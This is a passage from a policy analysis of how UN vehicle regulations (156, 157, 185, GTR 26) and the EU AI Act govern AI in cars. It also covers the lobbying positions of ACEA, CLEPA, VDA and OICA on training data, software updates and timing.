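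The risk assessment must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an assessor can ask about both attacks. Manufacturers could hardly call poisoned data irrelevant. The expert from OICA, the worldwide association of car makers, named it as a major issue when GRVA discussed *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), a joint paper by OICA and CLEPA, the association of European suppliers. But the regulation leaves it to the manufacturer or the assessor to raise the subject.

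### Regulation 156 and the retrained network

Suppose a manufacturer has sold 200,000 cars with a motorway pilot and discovers that the camera network sometimes misses motorcycles at dusk. Its engineers add thousands of dusk images and retrain the network. UN Regulation 156 governs how the new version reaches those cars. The manufacturer needs a certified software update management system, under which it has to:

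1. identify the cars that will receive the update and confirm that it is compatible with them;
2. assess whether the update affects any system that has an approval;
3. if it does, go back to the approval authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one;
4. protect the update from tampering, inform the owner, and make sure that a failed installation leaves the car on the old version or in a safe state.

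The new network clearly affects the approval under Regulation 157, because the car brakes based on what the cameras detect. Working out what else has changed is much harder. Engineers can often trace the effects of a conventional patch through a few lines of code, but retraining may change millions of learned values at once. A network that has become better at detecting motorcycles may have become slightly worse at detecting an unlit trailer. Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to assess the update, but it does not specify how much of the original testing to repeat.

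A UN expert group on AI has drafted a text under which regulated safety systems do not learn on the road, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle documents. Under the draft, retraining a system creates a new version, which must be validated and assessed again before it is released under Regulation 156.

In October 2026, the Netherlands suggested a lighter approach to the same group. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), manufacturers would run an "AI management system" covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring, alongside their systems for cybersecurity and updates. Model updates would then not need re-approval. The motorcycle fix would reach drivers sooner, but its safety would depend more on the manufacturer's own checks.

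### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted UN Regulation 185 under the 1958 agreement and its companion, Global Technical Regulation 26, under the 1998 agreement. Both deal with automated driving systems and are much broader than Regulation 157. Regulation 185 covers cars, vans, lorries, buses and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

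*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the requirements in the January 2026 draft of the global regulation. The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, as under the EU's driverless rules. The manufacturer must also produce a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from track tests, tests on real roads and credible simulation.

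After sale, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and update its hazard analysis with what it learns. The vehicle must store data about the system's performance, protect the data from tampering and make the data available in standard formats.

Crash reports arrive too late to prevent the crashes they describe, so regulators are also looking for earlier warning signs. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a study that the Commission presented in October 2026, which used data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Both measures could help authorities spot a deteriorating system, but the result would need confirming on automated vehicles, which may not crash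 in the same ways as human drivers.

Most of the driving requirements are qualitative. For example, the draft required that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", but it set no numerical limits like the 1.18 seconds in the lorry example. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. The overall standard, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, is performing at least as well as a competent human driver.

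This approach can cover situations that no fixed test anticipates, because an assessor can reject a safety case if the evidence is weak. But two assessors could reach different conclusions on the same evidence, and other countries would have to accept an approval from the more lenient one. The United Kingdom has also found requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provisions. In November 2026, GRVA submitted to WP.29 a guidance document meant to make practice more uniform.

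### When the new rules take effect

Regulation 185 should take effect around the end of January 2027, because the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives the parties six months to object. UN News had reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was too early for this regulation. The global regulation has no such date for manufacturers, because each country decides how to adopt it. China is adding more detailed requirements in a national standard that will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

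In the EU, Regulation 185 will overlap with the driverless rules in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The Commission's June memorandum does not explain how the two will fit together. Adding Regulation 185 to the type-approval list in Regulation 2018/858, or amending the driverless rules to match it, would trigger the duty to take the AI Act into account.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that WP.29's experts are already planning at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. If the final drafts need as long as Regulation 185 did after its January draft, they will take effect in early 2030.

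Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, want the system to stay in control during a handover until the user is physically able to drive and has responded appropriately. Sentient Futures, a non-profit that works on AI and animals, proposed counting animals as road users. Some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and GRVA's experts agreed to explore the proposal further.

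Neither text appears to contain specific requirements for learned models. Sidley notes that the draft global regulation does not mandate a particular technology, and *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) calls the adopted version technology-neutral. The draft did prompt some discussion of AI, including a paper that CLEPA and OICA submitted in December 2025 to clarify a "statement on use of artificial intelligence".

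Japan reopened the question in October 2026 with a paper on "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. These systems can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but it is hard to see why they made a decision, reproduce their behaviour or find the root cause of a crash. Japan proposed that experts first identify the problems, then discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then draft amendments. This implies that Regulation 185 does not already deal with the matter.

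### Validate, then freeze

In May 2023, GRVA debated a position paper in which CLEPA and OICA argued that existing UN regulations still worked for machine learning as car makers then used it. Manufacturers trained, tested and froze a model before installing it in cars, so it behaved in traffic like the version the authority had assessed, at least until the next update.

France welcomed the principle. The expert from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, went further and advised GRVA to consider a general ban on learning in use. Canada still preferred technology-neutral rules. The United Kingdom noted that machine-learning systems are difficult to test and later suggested provisions on training data. Japan raised concerns about what happens after deployment. The Commission's expert said the technology was difficult to evaluate and that monitoring after sale might help.

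Freezing a model deals with only some of these concerns. It stops a car from drifting away from its approved behaviour through learning, but a frozen detector trained on too few examples of children will keep missing them. A frozen model can also become less accurate as new kinds of vehicle or road marking appear.

Later that week OICA presented a draft resolution with guidelines on AI, and Germany's expert asked whether recommendations would be too weak. By January 2024 GRVA was calling the text a guidance document, a less formal status than a resolution. In March, OICA wanted WP.29 to endorse it, while Canada and the Commission thought endorsement unnecessary for a document that would keep changing.

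WP.29 adopted UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) in June 2024. It recommends that manufacturers validate AI systems before deployment, respect data protection law and consider safety, security and wider effects. An update that significantly changes certified functions should go back through certification. The recommendations are not binding, so an authority could not refuse approval solely because a manufacturer had ignored them.

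### The informal group on AI

In March 2025, the United Kingdom and Germany proposed a dedicated group on AI. UNECE's *AI* (2025) records three reasons:

- manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions;
- approval authorities and technical services had no frame of reference for auditing how companies developed them;
- "horizontal" AI laws, which apply across many sectors, might not suit the needs of the car industry.

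The third reason fits the AI Act well, although the proposal refers only to regulations "being developed regionally". The EU, Canada, China, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States supported the group, but the EU's representative added that the group's work should not prejudge whether countries needed binding rules. That reservation matters because the group was asked to review existing standards and laws and write guidance on good practice, not to draft a regulation.

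By April 2026 the group had a catalogue of 23 risks, including poisoned data, opaque model behaviour and changes in the world that make a model less accurate. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the catalogue matches each risk with possible remedies from sources such as ISO/PAS 8800, a standard on AI safety in road vehicles, and the EU AI Act. The Act is therefore influencing the UN work as a reference, even though the group was formed partly because of doubts about laws like it. CLEPA and OICA submitted a list of 14 risks, and the United Kingdom proposed six more about company organisation, including weak governance and too little independence between developers and testers.

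The work has taken longer than the year first planned. When the group asked for revised terms of reference in March 2026, the Commission's representative questioned whether they would still meet some countries' needs and whether the group simply needed more time. Sweden supported the revision but said that WP.29 would eventually have to clarify how authorities should assess AI. In June WP.29 extended the group's mandate by a year, according to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The formal document is due at the June 2027 meeting and must be submitted 12 weeks ahead, so the group has to finish it by about the end of March.

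## What ACEA asks for and how it presses its case

ACEA represents 17 manufacturers and was lobbying on AI before the AI Act existed. It now wants the rules for AI in cars to come through vehicle law, and it wants the Commission to wait until technical standards are ready before writing them.

### ACEA's papers on AI and data

ACEA published a position paper on AI in 2020, when the Commission was preparing a general AI law. It asked for "proportionate and flexible" rules, according to the summary in Connected Automated Driving's *Position Paper*, but that phrase is broad enough to fit almost any law. The paper also stressed what AI could contribute to driver assistance and automated driving.

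ACEA made a joint statement with other trade bodies in 2023 and took more specific positions in February 2026, when it commented on the Digital Omnibus. It welcomed later deadlines for high-risk AI and opposed introducing sector-specific AI rules before harmonised standards exist. Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and a company that follows one can presume it complies with the corresponding law.

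The Commission's simplification package also covered data. ACEA's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a set of amendments from March, proposed two changes that would affect how manufacturers train AI. The first would limit the ban on processing sensitive personal data to processing directly aimed at revealing information such as a person's health or ethnic origin. The second would let companies read a connected car's stored data without consent where this was strictly necessary for a purpose such as road safety.

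In July 2023, the German car industry association VDA argued in *Artificial Intelligence Act* that companies can avoid biased training data only if data protection law lets them collect enough data. This is a fair point, since a pedestrian detector needs many images of children at dusk. But ACEA's exemption would also reduce drivers' control over what their cars transmit, and its list of accepted purposes includes "scientific research and innovation activities with broad societal relevance".

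### Should AI rules for cars wait for standards?

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports delays in publishing the standards and in naming the national authorities. Without a standard, a manufacturer and its assessor have to decide for themselves when training data are "sufficiently representative". VDA complained in 2023 that such judgements would be subjective and that opinion about gaps in the data could change after a car went on sale. If the Commission wrote its own test for cars now and the standards bodies later chose a different one, a supplier selling the same person-detection software for cars and lifts would have to satisfy both.

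Some of the AI Act's requirements are also poorly suited to cars. VDA warned that human oversight could stop an emergency brake from working as intended. It also objected to continuous human monitoring of Level 3 systems, such as the motorway pilot, and Level 4 systems, which need no driver within their operating conditions. Both kinds of system are designed to make such monitoring unnecessary.

Long development cycles also make the timing of rules important. CLEPA, the suppliers' association, pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that companies were already training the automated functions that would reach the road in the next few years. A rule on how to choose training images is expensive to follow if it arrives after the training.

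The main problem with waiting is that Articles 8 to 15 can take effect for a car's safety AI only through vehicle law. The Commission has no deadline there, so the wait could last indefinitely.

Long development cycles are also a better argument for giving carmakers long lead times than for adopting rules late. If the Commission adopted a training-data rule in 2027 and applied it from 2030, engineers would know what it required before they collected their images. A vehicle rule also does not need a harmonised standard to work. The EU's driverless rules and UN Regulation 157, for example, contain their own braking formulas.

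ACEA's preferred order also differs from the one its allies describe. In its *Q&A* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association for digital industries, explained that the Commission would first put AI requirements into a sector's law and then ask standards bodies to adapt the general AI standards to that sector. Standards could still come first for cars, because the Omnibus tells the Commission to request standards that cover Section B products too, but DIGITALEUROPE expects the general standards to cover only part of the AI Act's requirements.

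Waiting makes most sense for requirements that need an agreed measure, such as how representative a dataset must be. A manufacturer could already record where its training data came from and which groups the data include, so waiting makes much less sense for that duty.

### Batches, new types and a task force

ACEA has three broader demands that would affect any future AI requirement. It first made them in December 2024 and repeated them in its *Automotive Omnibus* (2026), a set of amendments to a separate package on vehicle law.

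ACEA wants to group new requirements into batches. Manufacturers could then redesign and test a model once instead of several times, but some requirements would take effect later. If batches took effect every three years, a rule on training data that missed one batch by a month would be delayed by nearly three years.

A strict batching rule could also delay changes that car makers want. MarkLines' *ACEA releases recommendations for vehicle automation* describes an ACEA roadmap in six areas for getting automated vehicles onto European roads. Permission to sell robotaxis in unlimited numbers would probably come with new technical requirements, which the rule would also delay.

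The second demand, to apply new rules only to new vehicle types, would have a larger effect. The EU often introduces a vehicle rule in two steps. UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity, for example, applied to new types from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from July 2024. ACEA would drop the second step. If a data rule took effect in 2029, a model approved in 2028 could stay on sale until 2036 without anyone checking its pedestrian detector against that rule.

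An authority can extend an existing approval after a software update, so a network that the manufacturer retrained in 2032 might still belong to the 2028 type and be exempt from the 2029 rule. Exempting existing types makes good sense for a body shell, which is very expensive to change, but less sense for software that the manufacturer replaces several times during the model's life. Old sensors and processors may still limit what an update can fix.

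ACEA's third proposal is a task force within the Commission to check new legislation for consistency and for its impact on the industry. ACEA's amendments contain an example of what such a group might catch. The Euro 7 emissions regulation requires a laboratory test at −7 °C but sets no emission limits for it. A task force could similarly spot an AI requirement that has no method of assessment. It could also add another delay to rulemaking, especially if its members looked mainly at costs.

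### Where CLEPA and VDA differ

CLEPA and VDA both support regulating AI in cars through vehicle law. In a 2020 paper, CLEPA backed a general AI law for high-risk uses, with the technical requirements for cars set in vehicle rules. It wanted future UN rules on automated driving to count as AI requirements, so that suppliers would not face additional ones.

CLEPA also argued that if tests before sale are good enough, regulators have less need to know why a system made a decision, as long as the decision was right. This is reasonable in principle, but ten test runs would rarely reveal that a detector misses one child in 200.

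CLEPA's later statement, *Driving AI adoption in automotive*, added a concern specific to suppliers. They build AI models into well-defined systems, and CLEPA does not want regulators to treat them as providers of general-purpose AI.

VDA represents manufacturers as well as suppliers, and its requests cover the AI Act in more detail. In 2023 it wanted the Commission to have enough flexibility to adjust the Act's requirements when moving them into vehicle law. It proposed turning several data requirements in Article 10 into recommendations, and letting independent inspection units inside companies do some of the assessment because outside testers might not have the capacity. VDA also stressed that no vehicle yet used AI "end to end". That is less reassuring now that Japan has asked UN experts to examine such systems.

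VDA returned to the subject when the Commission consulted on its draft guidelines for high-risk AI. Its *Stellungnahme zur Klassifizierung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen* (2026) asked the Commission to confirm that cars will not need a parallel AI conformity procedure. It also asked for the guidelines to separate functions that inform a person from those essential for safe operation. With that distinction, a system that warns of worn brake pads might not count as a safety component, although the Commission's draft suggests that it would.

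VDA accepted that a manufacturer cannot avoid high-risk status just by calling a function a comfort feature. But it wanted a malfunction to count only if the resulting risk is reasonably foreseeable and substantial. It also argued that when a driver supervises an assistance system, the driver's control already reduces the risk.

VDA also asked whether type-approval counts as third-party conformity assessment under Article 6(1). Squire Patton Boggs assumes it does, but the draft guidelines explain the term mainly through the procedures for Section A products. If type-approval did not count, AI in cars would not be high-risk under Article 6(1). It would then also lose the exemption in Article 2(2), although the Commission would still have to consider Articles 8 to 15.

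### Working through OICA in Geneva

Car makers work through OICA in the UN negotiations. Its members are mostly national associations such as VDA, whereas ACEA's members are companies, so the same manufacturer can be represented in both. OICA's papers are therefore a good guide to what the industry wants, but they are not ACEA statements.

OICA often writes jointly with CLEPA. In June 2026 the two commented on the UN AI group's draft reference document. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, they asked for more on the safety benefits of AI and proposed removing or merging several of the listed risks. They wanted to remove a paragraph on "systematic performance disparities", a term that would cover a detector that works well for adults but badly for children. They preferred to rely on the preceding paragraph, which may partly overlap with it. Approval authorities have little else to guide them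 on learned models, so they could easily fail to ask about a risk that the document omits.

### The March 2026 letter and Section B

On 12 March 2026, ACEA and 47 other associations signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). They asked the European Parliament and Council to move sectors that already have product-safety rules from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. They also wanted a separate, fast-tracked law to postpone the Act's deadlines. CLEPA and VDA did not sign, but the Federation of German Industries, to which VDA belongs, did.

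Moving those sectors to Section B would not have affected the AI that steers a car, because vehicles were already there. It would have extended the treatment of cars to medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery. Car makers might still have gained, because their factories rely on machinery and some car parts count as radio equipment, which is in Section A.

The signatories say compliance would initially cost a small company up to €319,000, or €600,000 with certification and staff, plus up to €150,000 a year. The €319,000 figure comes from the Commission's impact assessment, and the €600,000 figure from a study for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. Both are estimates for companies that must comply with the AI Act directly, so they are of little use for estimating what AI requirements in vehicle law would cost.

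Parliament voted for the full move to Section B on 26 March. Negotiators agreed on a partial move on 6 May, the date given in the Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026). They moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment in Section A. For products that stayed, the Commission may limit particular AI Act requirements where the product's own law protects people equally well, according to the text published by the Council of the EU. The signatories also got a postponement, but in the Omnibus rather than in a separate law.

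### Critics of the move and industry's replies

Most of the public criticism concerned machinery, toys and medical devices. It still bears on cars, because the critics were attacking the system that already applies to them. DIGITALEUROPE set out their objections in April in order to rebut them:

- TÜV AI.Lab, which comes from the testing industry, found that 11 of the 12 product laws in Section A contain no AI-specific requirements, so moving products out would exempt them in practice.
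- The TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, predicted a regulatory gap of five to ten years.
- The German trade union confederation DGB feared that people who work alongside machines would lose protection.
- In an open letter, 32 organisations, including the consumer group BEUC and the digital rights network EDRi, warned of a gap in the protection of consumers, patients and fundamental rights.

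DIGITALEUROPE replied that all the high-risk obligations would remain and only the procedure would change. The Commission could add them through delegated acts, which are quicker than new legislation. Keeping products in Section A would cause delays of its own, because only about 20 of the 44 bodies that certify medical devices planned to seek approval to assess AI as well. DIGITALEUROPE also pointed out that testing companies earn money from extra assessments, though that does not show whether the assessments are useful.

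It also used cars as evidence, arguing that nobody accuses the EU of regulating AI in cars or aircraft inconsistently with the rest of the AI Act. This is too generous for cars, because the driverless rules have a gap on training data. Under the car model, the claim that all obligations remain is a prediction about what the Commission will do. The claim about speed also looks doubtful, given how late the Commission is with its rules for unlimited production of driverless vehicles.

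The firmer terms that the legislators set for machinery answer much of this criticism, but they did not extend those terms to cars.

The testing industry does not object in principle to regulating AI in cars through vehicle law. In *Themenvorschläge des TÜV Verbands zur KI-Regulierung beim automatisierten Fahren bei der Typprüfung* (2024), its entry in the German lobby register, TÜV Rheinland describes how AI requirements will enter type-approval and asks to keep independent testing by technical services. The company has a commercial interest in that testing, but keeping it would also address one of the critics' main concerns, that nobody independent would check the AI.

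### How much ACEA can take credit for

ACEA has what it wanted for cars, because AI requirements can only come through vehicle law and none has come yet. It is much harder to show that ACEA brought this about. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, already left cars to vehicle law. ACEA and CLEPA had both published papers in 2020, which may have influenced the draft. But the draft treated aircraft, trains and marine equipment the same way, and ACEA does not represent those industries.

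The timing is also a reason not to give ACEA's 2026 papers much credit for the Omnibus. The Commission proposed the later deadlines in November 2025, three months before ACEA welcomed them. In June 2025, DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025) had already recommended integrating AI requirements into sectoral laws. ACEA was one of 48 signatories to the March letter, and machinery makers had far more at stake in it.

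The clearest overlap between ACEA's requests and an official text concerns vehicle law in general. A document on the Automotive Omnibus, published by the Council of the EU, lists ideas to consider later, including introducing new requirements in batches and applying rules only to new vehicle types. ACEA had proposed both a year before the Omnibus appeared. But other groups may have asked for the same things, and the document leaves both ideas outside the Omnibus.
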